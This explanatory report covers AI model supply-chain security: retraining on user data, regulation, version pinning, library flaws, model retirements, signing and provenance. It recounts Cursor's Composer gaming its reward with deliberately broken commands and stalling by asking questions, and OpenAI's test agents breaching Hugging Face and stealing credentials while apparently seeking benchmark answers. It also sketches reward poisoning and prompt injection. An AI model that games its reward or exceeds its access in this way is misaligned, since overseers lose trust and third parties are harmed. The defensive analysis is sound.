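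Other companies retrain because it improves the product. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features, uses its customers' behaviour to train Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. According to Jackson et al., this approach is unusual because most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a model every few months.

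Cursor can't easily keep training while it holds back releases. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for actions that turned out well, and the calculation assumes that the version in training produced those actions. Once an update has changed the model, the old data describes how a different model behaved, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to get fresh data. If it kept training without releasing, its data would become increasingly stale. The shop in the refund example could go on training an unreleased model without this problem.

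A simplified version of Tab's reward, given as an illustration, also shows how a hostile user might interfere. The model gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one, and gets nothing for staying silent. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. Training therefore encourages any suggestion that users accept more than a quarter of the time.

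Suppose honest programmers accept a certain insecure suggestion 10% of the time, so its average reward is −0.15 and training suppresses it. If a share *a* of the accounts that see it are hostile and always accept it, the acceptance rate rises to 0.1 + 0.9*a*. Once *a* exceeds one sixth, that rate passes 25% and the average reward becomes positive. This would take an enormous number of accounts for a common suggestion, but a handful might be enough for one that appears only in code using an obscure library. However, so few acceptances would also have little weight in a large training batch. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and there is no report of anyone trying this attack.

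Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that writes and edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours, which allows several new versions in a day. The system collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into rewards and adjusts the weights. Cursor then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, and deploys it if it finds no significant decline. Daily Dose of DS dates the post to March 2026.

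The measured gains for Composer were modest. In a test of version 1.5 on live users, the share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor has since released two more versions, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so these figures describe an older model.

The safeguards caught real faults. At one stage, Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system discarded those examples instead of penalising them. Later it began asking questions to avoid risky edits, and the number of edits fell until Cursor's monitoring detected the change. The developers corrected the reward both times. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each trick "essentially becomes a bug report".

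That argument assumes that users want working code. A user who wants other people's code to be insecure would send the opposite signal, and the Composer post doesn't discuss such users. Composer's tests before release are a partial approval check, but a five-hour cycle leaves almost no time to notice a suspicious group of accounts. A company that needs fresh data could reduce the risk by giving each new version to a small group of users and keeping everyone else on a version that a person has approved.

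### Approving changes before they happen

Medical regulators face the same conflict, because a diagnostic model may improve with new data but a faulty update can injure patients. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. The manufacturer can, however, describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking authorisation again.

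The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts: the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The testing part must include acceptance criteria, fixed in advance, for a retrained model. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital's copy will adapt to local patients.

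Plans can cover automatic updates, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The agency says it will consider them but notes their extra complexity, and it suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on how far these updates may go. In the refund example, the boundary might be that no retraining can raise the limit above $110. The attacker could still raise the limit, but only to an amount that a person had already judged tolerable.

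The FDA's advice on test data is meant to keep devices safe and effective, but it would also hinder a poisoner. The agency recommends that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. Someone who corrupted the records at one hospital would then have no control over the examples that decide whether the new model passes. A backdoor could still go undetected if its trigger never occurs in the test data.

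The FDA's guidance, reissued in August 2025, isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) told clients that a plan could bring model improvements to market considerably faster, and advised them to tie each foreseeable update to procedures for data, testing, monitoring and cybersecurity.

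### The European rule on systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers retraining and poisoning in high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group of applicants and becomes more biased by training on its own decisions.

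That loop involves no attacker. The article's next paragraph covers hostile users, requiring high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. In the Act, "model poisoning" means tampering with ready-made components used in training, so a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model has to consider both the model and its own data.

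Article 15 requires a result but leaves the method to the developer, who could use an approval check, filters on user data, limits on each update or some combination. It doesn't require anyone to freeze a model or have a person approve each release, but a developer who releases every retrained model automatically would have to show that other measures were enough.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as employment, education and credit assessment. The earlier date for these uses was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

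Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company with an older system therefore has a legal reason not to change the design. If it retrains the system on user data, it will have to judge whether the retraining counts as a significant change.

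## The case for taking updates promptly

A pin blocks repairs as well as attacks. When researchers publish a flaw in a version that a company has pinned, the company keeps the flaw until somebody edits the pin, and any attacker can read the same report. Supporters of prompt updating consider this a greater danger than a poisoned release, because an attacker using a published flaw only has to find a company that hasn't installed the fix, while one poisoning a release has to corrupt a supplier's data or take over its account and then stay hidden.

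People who argue for prompt updates usually cite an example from ordinary software. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building websites, released a free fix for a serious flaw. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, failed to install it on one of its sites. Attackers got in that May, without anyone having tampered with Struts, and took the personal records of about 147 million people.

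Supporters of prompt updating also doubt that companies that refuse automatic updates will make manual ones. Approving a new version takes an engineer's time, the old version still works, and the person who set the pin may have moved to another team. Each skipped version makes the next change larger and harder to test, which gives the company another reason to delay. Researchers who studied npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, found that pinning causes this problem in ordinary software.

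OWASP partly supports taking updates promptly. In its 2025 supply-chain entry, it warns that outdated, unmaintained models lead to security problems. It tells organisations to adopt a patching policy and ensure each application "relies on a maintained version of APIs and underlying model". It also extends its older rules for web applications, which call for regular scans for known flaws, to development machines that hold sensitive data.

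The same list recommends file hashes and signatures for third-party models, and a signed inventory of components. A company can follow both recommendations by using the hash to confirm which version it has and the patching policy to limit how long it keeps that version. "Maintained" is harder to apply to weights than to libraries, because a library's developers often repair an old version, while the publisher of a downloaded model usually releases a successor and leaves the old files unchanged.

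OWASP's examples of real attacks support both prompt updates and pinning. In one, attackers broke into many servers through flaws in an already installed program, Ray, which is a framework for running AI workloads. In another, attackers tricked developers into downloading a malicious component of PyTorch, a library for building models. The Ray case is an imperfect argument for patching, though, because Ray's developers disputed the main flaw and had released no fix for it.

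### The model and the software that loads it

A company can keep a model pinned and still update the library that loads it. Two sets of flaws that became public in 2026 show why it should treat these as separate decisions.

The first set affected Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) puts its downloads at about seven million a month. Like Transformers, Diffusers is supposed to run code from a model's repository only with the user's permission. Zaban and Shani, of the security firm Zafran, found that a malicious repository could run code without permission because the library checked for code in one step, loaded the model in another, and applied different rules in each.

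The most serious flaw they found, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, let the loading step run a file that the check hadn't recognised as code. The attacker could supply a working model alongside that file, so the user would get normal pictures and have no reason to look further.

Another flaw involved timing. Diffusers fetched and checked the configuration file, then fetched the other files in a separate request. If the programmer had not specified a revision, each request used the newest commit at that moment. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in the researchers' tests, could get unapproved code to run. The attacker could not target a particular victim this way, but someone who kept changing a popular repository and changing it back would eventually affect a few downloads. A program that requested a specific commit hash would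 have been safe from this flaw, since both requests would have used the same commit.

A GitHub user called Vancir reported three related flaws. One let the attack work on a model in a local folder, because the library skipped the check for local files. A company that had copied a malicious model to its own storage would therefore have run the hidden code even with no connection to the hub.

Zafran reported its two findings on 19 March 2026. Hugging Face released the fix, Diffusers 0.38.0, on 30 April, or on 1 May according to *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026). The first flaw appeared in the public register of vulnerabilities on 14 May, and the full technical account followed on 27 July. A company that installed the release at once would have been protected two weeks before the listing. One that upgraded its libraries on 1 April and again on 1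 July would have run software with a publicly listed flaw for nearly seven weeks. Zaban and Shani describe no real attacks that used these flaws.

The table shows how the library version and model revision work together for a company that has not allowed models to run their own code.

| Diffusers version | Model revision | Attacker adds hidden code after the company chose the model | Hidden code was there from the start |
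|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0.38.0 | Newest files on `main` | Code runs | Code runs |
| Before 0.38.0 | Pinned commit | Company keeps the clean files | Code runs |
| 0.38.0 or later | Newest files on `main` | Library refuses the code | Library refuses the code |
| 0.38.0 or later | Pinned commit | Company keeps the clean files | Library refuses the code |

A company that had pinned both the model and an old version of Diffusers would have stayed in the second row until it upgraded the library. Pinning only the model would not have held back the fix, which was in the library. Zaban and Shani advise users to upgrade Diffusers immediately and to consider pinning model revisions as well. Pinning the model is still useful against altered weights, which the upgrade does not address.

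A flaw in the Transformers library weakens the protection that comes from pinning the model itself. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) reports that it affected every version before 5.3.0. When a user loaded a model in the normal way, a malicious configuration file could make the library download code from a second repository and run it with all the user's permissions, without any warning. The record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates from 24 May (*CVE-2026-4372*, 2026).

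Suppose a company had pinned a model with such a configuration file. On its own, the commit hash would have fixed the reference to the second repository but not that repository's contents. The attacker could have kept the code there harmless while the company tested the model, then changed it. Upgrading the library closes this route, whichever revision of the model the company uses.

Sometimes no upgrade is available yet. Zaban and Shani also found a timing flaw in Transformers that could harm people who had allowed a model's own code to run. Hugging Face's security team acknowledged the flaw, but the researchers named no version that fixed it. When there is no fix to install, pinning a revision is the protection users can apply, and the library prints a warning with that advice when the code has changed.

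Companies that need time to upgrade can limit what an intruder could reach. Mascellino quotes Jeremy Powell, head of security at the software company Sumo Logic, who recommends "unglamorous" defences such as restricting outgoing connections, dividing up the network and looking after passwords and keys. Scanners also help with forgotten pins. A published flaw in a library has an identifying number and a list of affected versions, so a tool such as GitLab's can warn a company that a pinned library needs replacing.

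### Whether newer models are harder to attack

Models have weaknesses that no library upgrade will fix. The best known is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. If each generation resists this better than the last, a company that stays on an old model keeps a weakness that its supplier has already reduced in newer ones.

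Anthropic's November 2025 tests of a browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on them for the user, suggest that the improvement can be large. An automated attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards, compared with roughly 11% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the previous safeguards. Because the model and the safeguards changed together, the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the model. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that safeguards alone cut successful attacks on its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%. A provider can often add safeguards such as filters around a model that customers have pinned.

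An independent test gives less support for updating to a model just because it is newer. In a public competition organised by the security company Gray Swan in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. When the organisers then ran the strongest attacks against 19 models, they found little relation between a model's resistance and its size or general ability. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the result is a reason for a company to compare two versions on its own tasks before assuming the later one is safer.

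Once a model is in general release on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service for models from OpenAI and other developers, Microsoft keeps the model's weights fixed. It applies security patches only to the runtime, the software that runs the model, and these don't affect the outputs. A customer with a pinned hosted model therefore still gets the kind of fix that Diffusers needed, without having to install it, but has to change version to get weights that are harder to fool.

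Anthropic's *Model deprecations* is less clear. It describes a "legacy" model as one that will receive no more updates, which might suggest that other models still receive them. Anthropic promises fixed weights under its recent model names, so these updates presumably concern the software around the model.

### What happens when a pinned version retires

On a hosted service, a pin lasts only as long as the provider keeps the version running. Azure makes customers decide in advance what happens when a version is retired, and offers three settings for standard deployments, in which customers share computing capacity.

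| Azure setting | When a new default version appears | When the version in use retires |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade once new default version becomes available | Azure switches the deployment to it | Azure switches the deployment to the current default |
| Once the current version expires | The deployment keeps its version | Azure switches the deployment to the next available version |
| Opt out of automatic model version upgrades | The deployment keeps its version | The deployment stops working and returns errors |

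The first setting updates the model automatically, with at least two weeks' notice before the default changes. The second pins the model until its retirement day and then updates it automatically, possibly to a model the customer has never tried. Only the third pins the model throughout, and it leads to an outage if nobody acts in time.

In Microsoft's schedule of June 2026, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many companies built on, was due to retire on 1 October, with GPT-5.1 as its replacement. Customers on either automatic update setting could expect Azure to move their services to GPT-5.1, while those who had opted out and done nothing by then could expect every request to fail.

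Private DevOps, a server-management firm, warned before the deadline that the companies most at risk were those that had deliberately pinned a version and forgotten about it, in internal tools and scheduled jobs that nobody had touched for a year. Customers with provisioned deployments, who pay for reserved capacity, faced the same risk even if they hadn't chosen to pin a version, because Azure never upgrades those deployments automatically.

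Microsoft may have postponed the date. *Model Deprecations and Retirements*, a list from the model reseller Core42, gives 14 April 2027 for the same version of GPT-4o. Synthflow's *Model deprecation dates* gives that same day for GPT-4.1, which Microsoft's June schedule listed for 14 October 2026. Customers had little reason to plan on extra months, since Microsoft tells them it doesn't grant extensions.

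In an earlier retirement, some customers had little chance to test the replacement model. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two older versions of GPT-4o for standard regional deployments, which keep processing in one region, and moved the customers to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available for that type of deployment in any region until then. Customers could try it on Azure's global service, but a bank or hospital that had to keep its data in one region might not have been allowed to send real cases there.

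Microsoft doesn't automatically upgrade Azure government customers' deployments if the new version is unavailable in the same region and deployment type. However, the government clouds usually run only one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. An agency that wants to approve each version has to finish its tests within those 30 days.

### How much notice customers get

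Providers vary widely in how much notice they promise before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, although an earlier edition of its *Model Deprecations* promised six months. Microsoft normally sets the retirement date at launch, 18 months ahead, and sends a reminder at least 60 days before it. Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing models, reports that this date was 16 October 2026 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that one Gemini preview model lasted less than three months.

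| Provider | What it promises for ordinary production models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months' notice | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retirement on 30 November |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Retirement date normally 18 months after launch, with at least 60 days' reminder | GPT-4o of November 2024: scheduled for 1 October 2026 |
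| Google | An earliest shutdown date | Gemini 2.5 Pro: no earlier than 16 October 2026 |

A company that approves new models every three months could miss an Anthropic retirement altogether, because sixty days' notice is shorter than a quarter. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14 months after its release, the undated alias stopped working along with the dated snapshot, so customers had to edit their code whichever name they had used. Anthropic promises to keep its newest models available for at least a year after release. Its retirement dates don't apply to every cloud company that sells Claude.

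OpenAI does not always give the full six months' notice. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would close the remaining GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, and OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period. Versions that customers had fine-tuned from GPT-4o close on the same day, and from 6 January these customers can no longer start training a replacement on OpenAI's self-service platform. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep an old model by arranging dedicated capacity.

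OpenAI and Microsoft also reserve the right to retire a model faster for safety or security reasons. If a provider discovered that it had released a poisoned version, customers would want that version gone, but those who had pinned it might have only days to choose and test another.

Microsoft's June schedule listed 13 July 2026 as the retirement date for its hosted copy of DeepSeek-V3-0324, but DeepSeek had published the weights, so anyone who saved them can run the model for as long as they have suitable hardware. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, but customers can't use them.

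A company that downloads a model can keep it indefinitely, without the deadline that makes hosted customers review their choice. Nobody tells the company when a weakness is found in an old model it still uses. The model may also depend on an old version of Transformers or Diffusers, which gives engineers a reason to keep that version despite its flaws.

### Updating on a schedule

People who pin model versions can accept nearly all of this and still refuse automatic updates. They argue that flaws and retirements are reasons for the company to update on its own schedule, after tests it has chosen. A monthly approval check also delivers the repairs, only a few weeks later, as long as someone carries it out.

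The providers give their customers similar advice. OpenAI tells them to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the answers before switching. Anthropic recommends thorough testing well before the retirement date. Microsoft's six-phase process for changing models, as summarised by news.baeke.info (2026), begins with checking the retirement schedule and includes a side-by-side comparison and a validation stage before the rollout. Such tests would show ordinary changes in behaviour, but they may not find a deliberately hidden backdoor.

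The reply is stronger for models than for libraries. A library fix is usually small, its release gives attackers a clue to the flaw, and the company can check within hours that its service still runs. A new model can change every answer, and its security benefit is often uncertain. The company can therefore reasonably install an urgent library fix within days but test a new model for several weeks. It can pin versions in both cases. For example, it can move promptly from Diffusers 0.37 to exactly 0.38.0 and still choose the new version deliberately.

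Someone also has to keep the schedule, so a company can give every pin a named owner and a review date, and test a successor when it comes out instead of waiting for a retirement email. A small firm with nobody to do this may be safer with automatic updates from a provider it trusts than with a pin that no one reviews. Azure's second setting is a reasonable compromise for such a firm because it keeps a tested version until Microsoft retires it and avoids an outage afterwards. For a service that handles payments or medical records, it would be better to keep a second approved model ready, so that an emergency retirement doesn't force the company onto an untested one.

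## The case for proving where a model came from

Most arguments about pinning and updating are about when a company should change versions, but some specialists in software supply chains think the model's origin matters more. Pinning keeps the chosen files unchanged without establishing who made them or what data went into them. If an engineer had pinned PoisonGPT, a poisoned model that Mithril Security built as a demonstration, the pin would have kept the poisoned files in place.

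These specialists want every model to come with evidence that a customer can check, such as a hash, a digital signature or a signed record of the training process. Each is for checking something different.

### What a hash establishes

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one byte of the file gives a different hash, and modern methods such as SHA-256 are designed to make it infeasible to build another file with the same hash. An engineer can record the hashes of a model's files on the day the company approves them, then compute them again a year later to check whether the files have changed.

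The check is only as reliable as the recorded hash. If the engineer copied the hash from the web page that offers the download, an attacker who replaced the file could have replaced the hash as well. Even a matching hash doesn't show that a file is harmless, as Cornelißen warned in the Mir2k case.

### What a signature adds

A digital signature connects a model's files to whoever signed them. The publisher signs the model's hash with a private key, and customers check the signature with the linked public key. If the check succeeds, somebody with the private key signed exactly these files. A hub that delivers the model can't alter it without making the check fail.

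The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists the hash of every file in the model, with one signature over the whole list. The list can include the tokenizer, the configuration and datasets, so a customer can detect a change to any of them.

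Publishers commonly sign only some of a model's files, such as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on this practice. The attacker changed templates and other small files outside the signature, and the signature check still succeeded. Signing and checking the whole release would have stopped the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do this, because they treat templates and configuration files as files they can keep editing.

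Private keys are hard to manage, and a thief who gets one can sign anything with it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) proposes avoiding long-lived keys by using Sigstore, a signing service built for open-source software. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, and the publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that login and typically expires after ten minutes. The computer signs the model's hash with the private key, which is then no longer needed. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that it can add to but not delete from.

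The log lets customers confirm that they have the same version as everyone else, not one an attacker prepared for them. It also lets publishers look for signatures they didn't make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who releases a model in the company's name.

Signing would help most when someone steals a hub account. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face in 2023. A thief with one of these could upload a model to the victim's repository, but couldn't sign it as the victim without controlling the victim's login at Google or Microsoft. Customers who required the victim's signature would reject the upload.

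Meiklejohn and colleagues accept that a reasonable person might object that other problems with open models may be more urgent, that the tools are still changing quickly, or that checking files this large might take too much computation. They answer the last objection with measurements on a server with 128 virtual processors. Hashing and signing the 30 GB of files for Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's smaller models, took about 1.5 seconds. The 2.3 terabytes of Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing. A customer has to do the same hashing to check the signature, so a company with a very large model may prefer to check it once on arrival rather than at every restart.

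### What a training record adds

A signature shows who signed a model but not how they made it. Software developers can record how they built software in a format called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record identifies the system that built the software and lists the instructions, settings and component hashes. For a model, the components would include the training data and any base model, and the system that ran the training would sign the record.

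With such a record, a customer who hears that a dataset was poisoned can look for its hash among the inputs. But if an attacker poisoned the data before anyone hashed it, the record will list the poisoned file without showing that anything is wrong. The record also stops when training ends. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out, SLSA doesn't cover how the finished product gets to the customer, so the customer still needs a signature on the files.

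Developers often keep their training data secret, so they are unlikely to publish a full list of inputs. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a way to answer questions about the data without revealing it. The developer hashes each item and arranges the hashes in a tree, combining them in pairs at each level until a single hash remains at the top. The developer publishes this top hash, called a commitment, and can't later change the items without changing the hash.

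To prove that an item was in the data, the developer supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that item to the top of the tree, which is about 27 hashes for 100 million items. The customer combines them and checks whether the result matches the commitment. A secret key assigns every possible item one fixed place in the tree, so the developer can also prove that an item was absent by showing that its place doesn't contain it. Building a tree of 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took a tiny fraction of a second.

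A customer could use this to check whether a known set of poisoned examples went into a model. The check would find only exact copies, since resizing a poisoned image changes its hash. A more serious weakness, which Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge, is that a developer could commit to a clean list and train on different data.

Researchers have proposed some ways to check that a model was trained on the data its developer committed to, without making that data public. A regulator could inspect the data in confidence, or the training could run on protected hardware that certifies what it processed. The developer could also publish a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the training used the committed data without disclosing it. As of 2025, no such proof system was practical for large models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a later proposal for enforcing claims about training,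 is a position paper that leaves its experiments to future work.

| Evidence | What a successful check establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash that the company recorded earlier | These are the same files | Who made them, and whether they were harmless at the time |
| Publisher's signature | Somebody in control of the publisher's key or login signed these files | Whether that was really the publisher, and whether the publisher is honest |
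| Signed training record | The training system reported these inputs and settings | Whether the inputs were clean and the system reported them truthfully |
| Commitment to training data | The developer hasn't changed the list since publishing it | Whether the developer trained on the data in the list |

### Who signs models

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a large publisher that signs its models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has used the OpenSSF standard to sign every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue. Meiklejohn and colleagues were also working with Kaggle, a model hub, to build signing into its uploads.

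Fewer companies seem to check the signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's serving software compares checksums (hashes that reveal damaged or altered files) automatically, but customers have to verify the signature themselves with another tool. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes checking signatures at download as generally still manual. The closest thing it found to an automatic check was an add-on that Red Hat ships for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. The add-on verifies a model's signature before the service starts, but only if an engineer has labelled the service for checking.

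Publishers on Hugging Face have long been able to sign commits with a personal key, but almost none have done so. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) in a snapshot from August 2022. Only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.19%) had proved to Hugging Face that they controlled the web domain they claimed. In 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues reported that fewer than 2% of models had signed commits.

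These figures suggest that few publishers will sign if it takes effort and nobody asks them to. However, they predate the OpenSSF standard, which doesn't require publishers to manage keys. The main registry of Python packages dropped its optional signatures in 2023 because few developers used them and customers couldn't verify many of those that existed. Maven Central, a registry of Java packages, refuses packages without a signature, so its publishers sign. Meiklejohn and colleagues want hubs to make signing the default when a publisher uploads a model.

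### Inventories and private copies

A company can't act on a warning about a dataset or base model unless it knows which of its models used it. An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and software. One established format is CycloneDX, an OWASP project that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) lists as the international standard ECMA-424. In a conference talk, Maruseac (2025) proposed combining these lists with signatures and training records, so that a company could find every model trained on a poisoned dataset before any of them went into production.

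The publisher usually writes the inventory, and a dishonest publisher can leave things out. A signature proves who wrote the inventory, but not that it is complete. A company can be more confident about an inventory of its own systems that records which model version each service uses, where that version came from and its hashes.

A company can also keep a private copy of each approved model, as Unit 42 recommends for sensitive or production systems. An engineer downloads the files once, verifies any signature, scans the files and records their hashes. The company's servers then load the model only from the company's own storage.

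Companies often change a model before running it, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. A common change is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so the model fits on cheaper hardware. This alters nearly every number in the weight files, and *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* calls the resulting loss of assurance a "verifiability gap". Fine-tuning and adapters cause similar trouble. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that signing becomes rapidly more complicated when several parties contribute parts of a model. The company's best remedy is to verify the original, convert it on its own machines, and sign the result itself, recording the original's hash.

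### Flagged models that developers still use

Developers of open-source software seldom check where a model came from, according to the largest study of the question. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories, at 21,313 places in the code.

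A flag means that an automatic scanner found signs of one of three threats: hidden code that runs when a program loads the model's files, unsafe operations that run when the model is used, or a backdoor built into the model's structure. A flag doesn't prove that anyone intended harm. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 references, was one that Hugging Face had published for testing software. The scanner doesn't look for data poisoning, so it could fail to flag a model that had learned a backdoor from poisoned examples.

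The most popular flagged model outside testing, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. Nguyen and colleagues found it in 449 repositories. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 models, only four of which had switched to the safer Safetensors format. Somebody using one of the others might never learn that its parent had been flagged, a link that an inventory should show. In total, the researchers counted 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones, and 1,239 public demo apps on Hugging Face that referred to a flagged model.

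To see how developers used the models, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. Their software turned each program into a graph of how data and decisions flow through it, then searched for recurring structures around the model's name. Some programs passed the name directly to a loading function, while others stored it in a variable first, sent it through a function of their own or loaded the model only under some condition. The conditions were practical, such as whether a copy was already on the disk. None of the patterns included checking the model's origin or comparing hashes.

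This is strong evidence that such checks are uncommon, but not that they never happen. The search kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software framework, so it could have missed a check used in only one project. It also couldn't detect checks that a company runs elsewhere, for example when copying a model to private storage. And since every project in the sample used a flagged model, these developers may be less careful than average.

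The researchers then checked whether the way the programs loaded the models exposed the programs to the flagged threat. They examined 289 models and found 553 loading paths that created this exposure. In 272 of these, the loading function offered no safeguard, in 261 the developer had omitted the safeguard or switched it off, and the other 20 involved threats that appear while the model runs. No model in this part of the study had a backdoor flag, so it provides no evidence about how often developers load backdoored models. The researchers did not run the programs, and they don't report any attacks on them.

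### When the hub itself is breached

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, raised a harder problem for people who pin models. Their programs usually request a particular commit and rely on the hub to send the right files. An intruder with enough control over the hub could make it send different ones.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes uploads. They then collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal clusters. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

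The company reported on 16 July that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are demonstration apps). It was more definite about its own software, describing the container images and published packages as "verified clean". Finding no signs of tampering in customers' models is weaker assurance than comparing every file with a trusted copy.

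Hugging Face published a longer technical report on 27 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post about that report, says the agents had obtained write permissions and reached a small number of the company's code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in its shipped software. The post doesn't mention permission to alter public models, but it stresses that finding no tampering doesn't show that tampering was impossible.

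The result is also less reassuring because the agents were apparently looking for answers to a benchmark, and a group that wanted to poison popular models would have used the same access differently. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who noted that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in simulation-only mode.

Pinning would protect a customer from such a group if the intruders could only save new files to a repository. But if they controlled the servers that answer download requests, they could send altered files whichever commit the customer asked for.

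| How the company loads the model | Intruder saves altered files to `main` | Intruder makes the hub send altered files for any request |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads `main` at every restart | Runs the altered files | Runs the altered files |
| Downloads a pinned commit at every restart | Runs the original files | Runs the altered files |
| Downloads a pinned commit and compares it with hashes recorded earlier | Runs the original files | Detects the change and refuses to start |
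| Loads its own stored copy | Runs the original files | Runs the original files |

In principle, a commit hash could expose the substitution because it depends on the repository's contents. But in an ordinary download, the program sends the hash as an address, and the hub uses it to look up the files.

Common download tools don't make the comparison in the third row for the customer. Ordinary software has lockfiles, which record a hash for each package so that the installer can reject a package that doesn't match. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers using AI models have no equivalent, so no mechanism ties a model's name to a verified hash. Hugging Face's Datasets library can verify the checksums of downloaded files, but skips this by default to save time. Even a tool that does check will miss the substitution if it gets the expected checksum from the breached hub.

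A company can close the gap with a short script that hashes each download and compares the results with a list in its own code repository. The hashes on that list must have been recorded before the breach. A company that first downloaded a model during the breach would have recorded the hashes of whatever files the hub sent, and later downloads of the same files would pass the check even if they had been tampered with.

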